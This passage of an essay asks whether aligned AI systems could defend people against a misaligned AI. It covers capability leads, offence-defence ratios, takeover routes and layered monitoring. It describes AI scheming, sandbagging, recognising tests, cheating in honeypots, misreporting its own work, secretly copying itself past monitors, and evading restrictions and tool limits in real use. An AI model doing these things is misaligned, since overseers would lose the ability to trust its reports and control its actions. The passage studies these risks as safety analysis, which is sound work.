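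This may well be how governments would approve the expansion. The public would be agreeing out of fear of a foreign rival, which isn't the consent Barten had in mind. Rivals could also expect to lose their nuclear deterrent within a few years, which makes Aguirre's warning of an early attack by them more serious. Shulman's plan would make people very safe once the ally had grown, but the years of growth might be more dangerous than the present.

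Barten also objected that an AI might be able to take over the world before any AI can build a large industrial base in space. A takeover could rely on hacking, persuasion and money, which all work in the existing economy. Shulman's plan requires an AI that can manage mining, manufacturing and rocketry, and people would have to wait while it builds. Amodei's remark that the physical world may respond too slowly for fast AIs gives Barten some support. Shulman assumes that an AI capable of this growth exists, so his answer doesn't settle what would protect people in the meantime.

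An aligned AI could do smaller jobs during that interval, such as repairing software or looking for rogue systems. It would not yet have vastly more resources than its opponents, so it would depend on being more capable than they are, and a lead in capability is easier to lose than a large lead in resources.

### How quickly a lead disappears

Suppose a rival's ability doubles every 4 months. An ally that is 4 months ahead is then twice as able. Now suppose an alignment tax slows the ally's progress by a quarter. Over 16 months, the rival doubles four times and the ally only three, so the ally loses its one-doubling lead. The two are then level, and the rival moves ahead after that.

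In general, if the lead is *L* months and the tax removes a fraction *s* of the ally's speed, the lead lasts *L*/*s* months. The doubling time doesn't affect this result, because faster progress widens the capability gap that each month of lead represents and also makes the tax close that gap faster.

| Speed lost to the alignment tax | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 8 months | Lead of 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
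| 10% | 40 months | 80 months | 240 months |
| 25% | 16 months | 32 months | 96 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 16 months | 48 months |

A fixed delay reduces a developer's lead less than a permanent slowdown does. If the developer tests each new model for three months before using it and otherwise keeps pace, a four-month lead shrinks to one month and stays there. If the test takes longer than the lead, the rival's model comes into use first.

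The tax might also be small or even negative. Customers may prefer a system that reliably does what they ask, which would earn its developer more money, and researchers can hand more of their work to an AI they trust. Shulman's mechanism depends on something like this, since it begins with an AI aligned well enough to do AI research.

### Leads in 2026

Nobody can measure how far aligned AI is ahead of misaligned AI, because nobody has established which systems are aligned. Researchers do measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. This gap is a useful substitute because it shows what a careless or hostile person can get. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't withdraw them or monitor how people use them. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that anyone who runs such a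 model privately can get around its safeguards.

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026), Edwards and Emberson of the research organisation Epoch AI compared AI models using an index that combines results from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average gap was four months. This test is lenient, since an open model passes if it comes out ahead in only 5 percent of the statistical resamples. When they required the open model to score strictly higher, the gap grew to six months.

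The gap averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, so on this measure it has widened slightly. Edwards and Emberson also give two reasons why the real gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best systems.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking ability alone and found that the gap between open-weight models and the frontier was narrowing. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI tested GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June. On 70 short tasks, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about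 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

Governments have published other estimates. CAISI tested another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April and put it about eight months behind the leading US models overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI found the same model five months behind on its short hacking tasks. The estimates range from about three to ten months, depending on the model, the skill and the date.

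AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In a related argument about AI takeover, Alexander puts the lead of closed models at about six months and expects it to continue. If the closed models were aligned and the open ones dangerous, the aligned AIs would have six months to warn people, prepare and choose a strategy. He adds that nobody currently knows how to align AI, so the models that now hold this lead aren't aligned.

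Six months may be enough to repair much important software, if its owners install the repairs, but it isn't enough for Shulman's plan at ordinary rates of growth. If resources double yearly, a 4-month head start gives a resource ratio of only about 1.26 to 1. The ally would have to double its resources about every 40 days to reach 8 to 1 with the same head start.

An attacker can also partly make up for a model's weakness by running it more times if it is cheap. AISI estimates that one long attempt at the simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek, the weaker model, for the price of one with Claude. More attempts wouldn't help with a step that DeepSeek can never complete.

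A model only a few months behind the leaders can fail every time at the hardest steps. In July 2026, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared another new Chinese model with the strongest closed ones. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the detailed results. The testers measured how far each model got towards exploiting 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser. The leading US models averaged 76.2 percent and Kimi K3 averaged 32.2 percent. The US models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases, and Kimi K3 in none. On the simulated network attack, Kimi K3 averaged 17 of the 32 steps, against 28.5 for the US models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

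The Decoder suggests that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests than on hacking. A US government adviser has accused Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, of doing this with an Anthropic model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so the model's outputs would have contained little about hacking to learn from. If the explanation is right, a leading developer can keep more of its lead in areas where it restricts access. Alexander made a similar argument in 2015 about published research rather than a model's answers.

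The largest companies are much closer to each other than to the open-weight developers. On the same Epoch AI index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 between 156 and 157, and Meta's Muse Spark about 155. These scores' margins of error overlap, while the average gap between closed and open models was 8 points. An aligned AI built by one of these companies would have a lead of some months over the open models, but little or none over a rival company's system, which might be the misaligned one.

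### What a sudden jump would change

All of these estimates come from a period of fairly steady progress, when an AI four months behind was somewhat worse but not helpless. In a hard takeoff, the same four months would produce a much larger gap in ability. Suppose a developer finds a method that doubles its system's ability every week, and its nearest competitor finds it four months later. By then the leader's system has doubled about 17 times and is more than 100,000 times as able as when it started. Four months would be an ample lead for an aligned AI, but an aligned AI that far behind a misaligned one would have no realistic chance of protecting people.

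Such a jump would also put cautious developers at a disadvantage. If a developer with a four-month lead paused for five months to test its system, a competitor's system could jump first. The tests would also be less informative, as Alexander argued in 2015, because there would be almost no intermediate stage between the weak system that developers had checked and the far stronger one it became.

LeCun told The Hub that the idea of AI becoming superintelligent in a single event is science fiction. If progress stays gradual, a lead of a few months would not be enough for anyone to win outright. Altman's balance between many AIs would then be more plausible, and an aligned AI slightly behind the most advanced one could still help restrain it.

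The recent record is somewhere in between. AISI reports that two closed models from April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023. It warns that the gap of 4 to 7 months between open and closed models doesn't predict when open models will match these two. The jumps were far from a hard takeoff, and two competing companies made them in the same month, so neither pulled far ahead of the other. The results for Kimi K3 suggest that developers of open-weight models did fall behind for a time.

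### If the misaligned AI is ahead

Shulman's mechanism would work just as well for a misaligned AI. If such a system had a three-year head start in building industry, it would have the 8-to-1 advantage, and the aligned AI couldn't catch up. An alignment tax makes this outcome more likely, since developers who skip alignment work move faster. LeCun's argument doesn't rule it out, because the best-funded developer may be the one whose system is misaligned.

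An aligned AI that is less capable than the leading, misaligned system could still be useful early on. While the misaligned system runs on its developer's machines, people control its electricity, its network connections and what it is allowed to see. They can give a weaker AI full access to the misaligned system's records to look for signs of sabotage. Many weaker AIs could also together have more computing power than the leading system, but this helps only if they stay on people's side.

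The one small example so far came in July 2026, when AI models belonging to OpenAI, a leading developer, attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for others. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face fought off the attack with considerable effort and the help of open-weight models. The defenders therefore succeeded with models that were probably several months behind the attacking ones. But the attack targeted a single company and was not an attempt at takeover, and OpenAI could switch its own models off.

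A more capable misaligned AI would probably not reveal itself so early. Its owners might believe it was their aligned ally and give it more computing power and access because it was the best system available. A less capable aligned AI would have to discover the deception while people could still turn the misaligned one off, and persuade them to believe it over a more capable system that had served them well.

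## Can defence hold when both sides have advanced AI?

An aligned AI can have far more resources than its opponent and still lose if defending costs much more than attacking. The offence-defence balance can be written as a cost ratio *k*, the number of units a defender must spend to cancel one unit of attack. If *R* is the defender's resources divided by the attacker's, defence holds as long as

*R* > *k*.

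In Shulman's growth argument, the ally has an 8 to 1 advantage in resources. Suppose the attacker spends its single unit on an attack that takes *k* units to cancel. If *k* is 3, the ally cancels the attack and has 5 units left. If *k* is 20, the ally's 8 units cancel only 40 percent of it. Waiting doesn't help, because the ratio stays the same, so the ally needs a long enough head start. If resources double every year, the head start has to be more than log₂ *k* years, which is about 1.6 years for a *k* of 3 and 4.3 years for a *k* of 20. With a head start of four months, defence would hold only if *k* were below about 1.26.

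Within a conflict, *k* differs between hacking and disease, and it can fall as the defender works, since a software flaw usually stays fixed once repaired. The attacker also chooses where to strike. Suppose there are five routes to a takeover, each with a *k* of 3, and defences on one route are useless on the others, as vaccines are useless against hackers. The ally then has to prepare for a full attack on every route, which takes 15 units rather than 3, so 8 are no longer enough. Computing power can move between tasks in seconds, so the ally wouldn't have to buy it five times over, but it would have to buy air filters and missile interceptors in advance and put them in the right places.

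Otto.barten and Martin call this the "many-to-one" problem and think it has often given attackers the advantage. They go through the possible routes one by one in their 2025 analysis.

### Takeover routes and domains

They begin with a slow kind of takeover and a fast kind. In the slow kind, an AI that people had come to depend on could gain control of factories and other physical resources, then make a coordinated strike against everyone who could resist, perhaps with robots or biological weapons. In the fast kind, which they call a "blitz", an AI would attack from inside the laboratory. It might be superhuman at a few things, such as hacking, and only about as good as a person at long-term planning. It would try to cause chaos and extort money or cooperation to gain time to gather resources.

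Many people doubt that an AI would gamble on a blitz when it could wait. Besides the fear of replacement, otto.barten and Martin suggest that it might attempt one because it wants something less than world control or overestimates its chances. A blitz is easier to prepare for in one respect, because the AI has to rely on existing weaknesses, which people can fix beforehand, whereas in a slow takeover the AI may help design the defences.

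Only some defences require takeover-level AI. Companies can check orders for synthetic DNA without any AI, and weaker AI can help to find flaws in software. When a defence does require takeover-level AI, people must be able to rely on that AI's alignment, so doing more with weaker tools reduces how much they have to trust it.

Otto.barten and Martin then estimate who has the advantage in six domains. They describe these estimates as speculative.

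| Domain | Balance now | What advanced AI could give attackers | What it could give defenders | Main uncertainties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Strongly favours attackers | Faster creation of new pathogens | Faster detection, and countermeasures that many places can produce | Whether detection keeps pace with creation; whether people accept vaccines that spread by themselves |
| Cyber | Moderately favours attackers | Faster discovery and use of flaws | Mathematical proof that software is correct, automatic repair, secure hardware | Whether proof works for large systems; how soon owners adopt defences |
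| Information, whole populations | Unclear, perhaps favours attackers | Propaganda on a large scale | Verification and tools against manipulation | Whether truth tends to win |
| Information, individuals | Unclear | Arguments tailored to one person | AI advisers that detect manipulation | Whether AI can overcome strong convictions |
| Physical | Depends on the situation | New weapons and better drones | Surveillance, rapid response, stronger infrastructure | Speed of response; unknown weapons |
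| Economic | Uncertain | Income from legal and illegal business | Aligned AIs that fill valuable roles first | How much money a takeover needs; whether those AIs collude |

The economic defence is the least familiar. If aligned AIs already do most of the profitable work, a rogue AI has fewer ways to earn money. Otto.barten and Martin doubt this defence because a rogue AI could still make money through theft and fraud, which aligned AIs would avoid, and because a takeover might not require much money.

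They would combine defences in each domain with monitoring of AI systems and tools that help officials decide quickly. They give the example of an imaginary logistics AI called LogiCore-7, which passes its alignment tests and then secretly copies itself to other machines. A separate security agency notices unusual network traffic, and an independent monitor detects that the AI is using too much computing power. Officials put the two reports together and disconnect the system in time. The example assumes that the AI leaves traces, that it hasn't corrupted either monitor, and that officials act promptly. It illustrates how several imperfect defences could work together but doesn't provide evidence that they would.

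### Layers and domains

Engineers call this arrangement the Swiss cheese model, because each slice has holes but a second slice may cover them. Suppose an attack has to get past three layers, each of which misses 20 percent of attacks, and that the layers fail independently. The share that gets through all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 percent.

Now suppose there are five domains, each of which defenders hold with a probability of 95 percent, and losing any one of them is enough for a takeover. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of holding all five is

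0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, or 77 percent.

Three poor defences therefore stop more than 99 percent of attacks if an attack must get past all of them. If five good defences each protect a different domain, and a failure in any one is a disaster, the chance of disaster is 23 percent. Defenders would need about a 99.8 percent chance of success in each domain to have a 99 percent chance of holding all five.

Both calculations depend on whether failures are independent. If the three layers all run on the same AI model, they may miss the same attacks, and up to 20 percent would get through. If the five domains succeed or fail together, the chance of holding them all rises towards 95 percent. Repeated attempts also improve an attacker's odds. If each attempt has an independent 0.8 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 55 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

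Otto.barten and Martin state the problem of parallel domains as a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defence fails if attackers can win in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. This is true by definition, so the dispute is about which domains are sufficient. An AI that controlled every computer would still depend for a time on people to run power stations and chip factories, and those people might stop working if they realised what had happened. But an AI with a weapon that could kill most people might not need to win in any other domain. Defenders can gain a lot by making a domain insufficient for a takeover, for example by keeping essential machinery under manual control.

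### What obeying the law costs

An allied AI could take several legal forms, from a security company to an arm of the state. Only the more powerful forms could act against a system that had not broken into a client's machines. Otto.barten and Martin note that a developer could hand its AI to a government, which has more legal freedom. If the AI served as a close adviser to a head of government, it could recommend anything the constitution allowed.

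If the law keeps an ally from using half of its resources in time, an advantage of 8 to 1 becomes 4 to 1, which is still enough when *k* is 3 but not when *k* is 5. An ally that ignored the law might turn the public and the authorities against it. Otto.barten and Martin imagine a backlash so strong that the ally would have to take over the world itself before it could break even minor laws.

They conclude that nobody knows which side has the advantage, so solving alignment might not be enough. In the comments on LessWrong, Seth Herd argued that defences of this kind might work against human-level AI but not against a superintelligence that plans and invents far better than people do. He expected them to make people safer for months or years, but thought only nonproliferation or a benevolent takeover would probably suffice in the long run. He also thought existing nuclear weapons were the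 largest danger. Barten agreed that people assume very different levels of AI ability when they discuss the question, and suggested planning for both outcomes.

Another reader, Ben Pace, suspected an AI had written much of the analysis. Barten confirmed that AI had helped with up to about half of it, and said he and Martin had edited the text heavily and stood by it. Either way, the estimates in the table are two people's judgements and are not based on measurements.

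### Cyber attack

The tools people use to control AI are software, so the cyber domain may be the most important one to defend. In Patel's interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), Shulman pointed out that training, monitoring and any future lie detector for AI all run on computers. An AI that secretly took over those computers could send its overseers reassuring reports while they kept building factories and robots for it. People might lose control at that moment and find out much later. Shulman also thinks computer security is far worse than physical security.

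Defenders' best opportunity is the preparation time that AISI describes, when attackers have only weaker models. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) suggests that the leading systems could find and repair flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them. It recommends that companies release new systems in stages, so that others have time to prepare, and that governments encourage companies to give defenders access. It cites two US research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, as an early example of preparation because they invested in protecting infrastructure before AI tools for finding flaws became widespread.

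The government tests on the Chrome browser in July 2026 suggest that this opportunity exists. A defender using the leading US models could have looked for dangerous flaws that an attacker with Kimi K3 could not yet fully exploit.

But these tests measure progress in attacking. Defenders who find a flaw still have to write a correction and check that it doesn't break anything else, and then every owner has to install it. Hospitals and power companies may be unable to stop their machines every time an update appears. Publishing a correction can also draw attention to the flaw on machines that haven't been updated yet.

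Suppose defenders find a flaw four months before attackers can use it, and publish a patch the same day. If half of the remaining vulnerable machines receive the patch each month, about 6 percent are still vulnerable by the time attackers can use the flaw. If it takes four months to patch half of the machines, the figure is 50 percent. An AI that finds flaws ten times faster changes neither figure unless it also makes patches easier to install.

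Cheap attempts also help the attacker. A hundred attempts at AISI's simulated network attack would cost about $119 at the price it estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That many attempts would give the attacker a better than even chance of getting through the three layers described above, if each had the same independent chance of success. That assumption favours the attacker, since many attempts may fail for the same reason, and defenders may notice the first ones and respond.

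In the longer run, defenders could have the advantage in this domain. If they can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification, attackers will find no violations of that specification, however much computing power they have. AI might make such proofs practical for ordinary software. Otto.barten and Martin are unsure whether the method will work for large systems, and a proof does not protect against mistakes in the specification or faults in the hardware that runs the program. Replacing the world's old software would also take time, and attackers could exploit its flaws until then.

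### Biological attack

Otto.barten and Martin rate biology as the domain that most favours attackers, but in *Envisioning a world immune to global catastrophic biological risks* (2020), Shulman expects defence to win there eventually. He argues that if the cost of reading genetic material keeps falling, countries could constantly test the places and objects people come into contact with for new pathogens. Because this would take only a tiny share of their economic output, and hospitals want the same equipment for other purposes, he thinks many nations will probably have enough of it by 2050.

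The plan also relies on physical barriers, sterilisation and robots. Workers in the most secure laboratories already handle deadly pathogens in sealed suits, with thorough sterilisation. Shulman expects improvements in these measures to let societies contain any new disease immediately, at a price that keeps falling. Defenders can use them without knowing the pathogen in advance, and they are of little use to an attacker. A good air filter works against many airborne diseases, so defenders can buy it once, while an attacker has to pay for each new pathogen. Defenders' costs would therefore fall relative to attackers' with every further attack.

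The opposite view is that attackers will have their weapon before most people have their filters. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), the physicist Michael Nielsen worries about a "recipe for ruin", a cheap technology that could kill nearly everyone. Nobody knows whether one exists, but Nielsen considers an engineered virus plausible, and notes that researchers in the 2000s accidentally made a form of mousepox that killed even vaccinated mice. He sees no reason why each attack should have a defence of similar cost, and points to nuclear weapons as a simple technology that is very hard to defend against.

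Nielsen also thinks an aligned AI's refusal to help offers little protection once many people can run their own models. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that it cost only a few hundred dollars to make an open-weight model much more helpful with dangerous biology. Some people would want that help. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with more than 10,000 recruits, tried in the 1990s to end the world with chemical and biological weapons. It killed dozens of people but fell far short of its aims.

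The cult's failure is also evidence that such attacks are difficult. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* draws on conversations with people who have worked in laboratories for decades. They think AI researchers focus on the steps where AI could help and neglect the practical obstacles that have kept biological weapons rare, including access to suitable facilities. AI lowers some barriers, but a well-informed beginner may still fail at the others. In a January 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Richard Moulange thought that AI was giving the most dangerous help to mid-tier actors rather than amateurs. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* adds that the barriers are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to tell whether AI is reducing them.

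These obstacles may matter less to a takeover-level AI than to a cult. The AI would have expert knowledge and could hire or deceive people. In Patel's interview, Shulman said that biological weapons need less physical equipment than any other weapon of mass destruction. The Soviet Union employed about 50,000 people on them without achieving much, but he thinks modern biology is far more powerful. An AI might not have to use such a weapon. If it could credibly threaten to kill most of a country's citizens, the government might hesitate to destroy the data centres running the AI.

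So the dispute is largely about timing. Shulman's date of 2050 is of little use if a misaligned AI arrives in the next few years. *The Four Pillars*, a plan on the LessWrong forum, proposes faster measures. Its first three pillars are meant to save lives and keep essential industries running in the earliest stage of a catastrophe, for instance by giving essential workers protective equipment. It suggests they might be feasible by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. The fourth, medical treatment for the specific disease, can come only after someone has identified the disease.

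A billion dollars is little compared with what AI companies spend, so a shortage of money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The plan would also help against natural epidemics and human attackers, so it is worth having even for people who doubt that AI will ever attempt a takeover. But the equipment would go to essential workers, leaving most other people exposed at first, so the plan might preserve a civilisation without preventing enormous loss of life.

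### Physical attack

People currently have their greatest advantage over AI in physical force. One reason, given in Patel's interview with Shulman, is that the largest AI systems run in a limited number of huge data centres, which governments can identify and, if necessary, destroy. This makes an openly hostile AI vulnerable at first, so Shulman expects a misaligned AI to prefer secrecy.

The advantage could disappear quickly if people built large numbers of robots and let AI control them. A country might do this because it feared a rival, and then find that its automated army no longer obeyed orders. Shulman thinks resistance after that point would be hopeless. Guerrillas have defeated stronger armies partly because the occupiers had legal and moral limits and couldn't watch everyone, whereas an AI could use the cameras and microphones in billions of phones.

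Better technology can also outweigh greater numbers. Shulman says that in the early stages of the two Iraq wars, Iraqi losses outnumbered American losses by around 100 to 1, largely because American weapons were better aimed. If AI gave one side a similar advantage, having 8 times as much equipment wouldn't protect the other side. The value of *k* therefore depends partly on the capability lead.

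Defence is especially hard against nuclear weapons, since stopping a missile generally costs more than launching one. Governments have relied on deterrence instead, but Shulman gives two reasons why AI might undermine it. Better analysis of sensor data could reveal where submarines carrying nuclear missiles are hidden, making a surprise attack on them possible. And a misaligned AI might not fear retaliation, because it may not care about losing individual copies of itself. If some copies survived in a remote place with the equipment to rebuild industry, it could accept a war that destroyed everything else. Such equipment is far beyond present technology, so this second danger would probably come later.

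### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, wants to shift the cost ratio between attack and defence in defenders' favour before a conflict starts. His *d/acc* (2025) develops decentralised and democratic defensive acceleration, an idea from an essay he published about a year earlier. People would speed up technologies that help defence more than attack, and prefer those that don't require giving a central authority more power. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software, and tools that help people judge what is true.

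He illustrates the idea with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. An update lets pocket air testers detect the new virus, and buildings already filter their air. About 60 percent of people wear masks when a tester finds the virus nearby and stay at home when they are infected, and the disease dies out within two months.

Several measures can together shrink an outbreak that none of them could stop alone. Suppose each infected person would normally infect four others. If air filters halve that number, it falls to two. If masks and staying at home then prevent 60 percent of the remaining infections, it falls to 0.8. Each group of cases is now smaller than the one before, so the outbreak shrinks. An attacker could still release a pathogen in many places at once or design one that spreads more easily, and defenders would then need stronger measures.

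*d/acc* differs from the ally strategy because Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". A filter or a verified program protects its owner whether or not any AI is aligned. Buterin would also reject the overwhelming central power in Shulman's plan, because the centre may be the source of the danger. An aligned AI could help invent the defences, but people could check each one before relying on it, which requires much less trust than giving an AI command of an army.

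Bernardi and colleagues recommend something similar, which they call societal adaptation. It means reducing the harm from AI while taking as given which systems exist and who can use them. They sort the measures by what they accomplish:

- Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or more costly, as when a company hides its employees' contact details from fraudsters.
- Defence keeps the attempt from succeeding, for example by training staff to recognise fraudulent messages.
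- Remedy limits the damage afterwards, as when a hospital has backup power.

Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation mainly because controls on developers become harder to maintain as more people can afford to build AI. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. They present adaptation as a complement to such controls, not a replacement. They also warn that AI may create problems faster than society can respond. People took decades to act on the dangers of smoking after understanding them, and some harms from AI might become irreversible in that time.

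Nielsen makes the same objection to relying on defence in general. People usually allow a new technology and deal with its problems as they appear. Nielsen accepts that this has worked for thousands of inventions, but it works only if the early problems are small enough for people to survive. A sudden advance can surprise even experts, as when Admiral William Leahy assured President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

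Buterin says the most persuasive criticism of his original essay came from people concerned about AI safety. They agreed that half a century would be enough to build all these defences. But they thought human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three after that, in which case somebody also had to slow down the dangerous technology.

The risk depends on the length of the gap between attackers gaining a catastrophic capability and adequate defences being ready. Suppose attackers gain the capability in five years, defences take ten, and the chance of a catastrophic attack is 5 percent in each year between. The total risk over those five years is about 23 percent. If people delay the dangerous capability by two years and keep working on defence, the gap shrinks to three years and the risk to about 14 percent. If defensive work also stops during the delay, the gap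 starts later but still lasts five years.

In reply to his critics, Buterin proposes making people legally liable for the harm that AI causes, including its users, providers and developers. He also suggests holding the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and uses it to cause a catastrophe. This would give owners a strong reason to install security fixes promptly, since delays can waste the defender's head start in cyber security. A small hospital might not be able to afford either the liability or the fixes, so some owners would probably need public help.

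If liability isn't enough, he would prepare a "soft pause", in which governments could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips might need weekly approval from three international bodies, which could approve only all the chips or none. He thinks a year of urgent preparation could be worth a hundred years of complacency. So even a leading advocate of defence would turn to a form of prevention if dangerous AI were close.

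Buterin admits that liability does nothing about armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster. *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*, a LessWrong post, argues that defensive acceleration works only if inventors keep choosing technologies that favour defence, and society keeps rewarding them for it, long after its present supporters have died. The post accepts that religions, markets and democracy have lasted for centuries as ideas, but doubts that a shared preference for defensive technology would still guide inventors in 2200 if their incentives favoured other technologies.

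## Can people know that the ally is aligned?

An AI meant to command drones or protect a power grid is harder to test before use than an air filter, because nobody can yet inspect its aims directly. Developers therefore judge a system mainly by its behaviour, and they have to decide whether to give it power before they have seen how it uses power.

### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence

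A test is informative only if a misaligned system would often fail it. Suppose people think a system has a 10 percent chance of being misaligned, and an aligned system always passes the test. If a misaligned system passes only one time in ten, a pass reduces the chance of misalignment to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.011, or about 1 percent.

Suppose a misaligned system can usually tell when it is in a test, and so passes nine times in ten. A pass then reduces the chance that the system is misaligned only from 10 percent to about 9 percent. More tests of the same kind add little evidence, since a system that recognised the first one will probably recognise the others.

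A misaligned system would have a reason to pass an alignment test if it understood that its developers might retrain it for failing. Researchers call it *scheming* when a system behaves as its developers wish so that it can keep aims they would reject and pursue them later.

A system can also pass every test without pretending and still be dangerous, because power would give it options it didn't have during testing. The online essay *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* calls the most demanding standard the "god emperor test". An AI passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even when it could do whatever it liked. According to the essay, most people would fail, including ethical ones. Developers can't run this test without giving the AI real power.

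### How often models recognise tests

In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same model with different safeguards. It had tested Mythos 5.2 in many simulated situations. For each one, an investigator used tools that reveal part of a model's internal activity, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how much the model had treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant that the model's awareness of being tested was connected to a concrete choice it made.

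*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (Cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 percent of the transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how evaluation awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. A model might behave better because it wants to pass, or worse because it thinks nothing in the scenario is real. In the second case, the tests would make it look less aligned than it is.

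*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (Peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment using a honeypot, which is a task with a tempting way to cheat. When the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring the behaviour of AI agents, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 percent of runs, compared with 34 percent without the line. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which cheated in 53 percent of runs with it and 57 percent without it.

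People who distrust tests would expect this pattern, but the evidence is thin. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and chose this line because it seemed likely to be revealing. The model was also told about the test, so it didn't have to recognise it.

The rest of the results suggest that certifying an ally would be difficult. Across a set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 seemed to cheat in only about 10 percent of runs, against about 30 percent for Opus 5.5. Peralice at first wondered whether Anthropic had solved the problem, but later found that Fable 5.2 had misreported which numbers its own code used and had cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. Peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, and that it has improved greatly only on shortcuts it can recognise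 as bait.

Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* explains that the company also considers the possibility that a model might sandbag, or deliberately do badly in a test of dangerous abilities, to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Anthropic is trying to make its tests more realistic. For an ally, this gets harder as the stakes rise, because the most important test would have to convince a very capable AI that it already controlled an army.

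### The record in 2026

Developers have some direct evidence about their current models. Anthropic publishes a rating of the risk that misalignment in its models will cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, said the company had assessed its most capable generally available model as posing "very low" alignment risk. In August, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after it and others disclosed how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, kept the rating at "low".

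Anthropic can give a low rating without having established what its models' aims are. The company first argues in its report that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, and later that safeguards would probably prevent some of the harm. These are good reasons to think that today's models won't cause a catastrophe, but they would not apply to an ally, which needs greater abilities and more freedom to act.

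The report also concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment of an unknown kind is "very unlikely". It supports this with four claims, none of them stronger than "unlikely". They concern experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the training methods themselves and the results of alignment tests. Four moderate pieces of evidence can justify a stronger conclusion, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. If models recognise when they are being tested, both the experience with earlier models and the latest test results may look better than they should.

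Outside readers have mostly accepted the rating while questioning the reasons for it. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, questioned the report's methods but agreed that the risk was low. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2 in November, although the model's greater abilities had weakened some of the supporting claims. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees but worries that, because Anthropic describes each model by its differences from the last, it could keep relying on an argument that many small changes have together undermined.

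Test results have improved. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model had the best scores so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. It was much less likely than recent models to exceed its limits or take actions that are hard to reverse. But this model also showed test awareness in 36 percent of transcripts, so part of the improvement may come from recognising the audit. Nobody has published an estimate of how much.

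Models also misbehave outside simulations. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, or got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. It had also used link-shortening services to evade a web-fetching tool's limits. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had minimal effects and were much less serious than the security incidents it had reported earlier in the year. The cases show a system treating limits as obstacles, which would be a bad trait in a system with police powers, though they don't suggest a plan to seize power.

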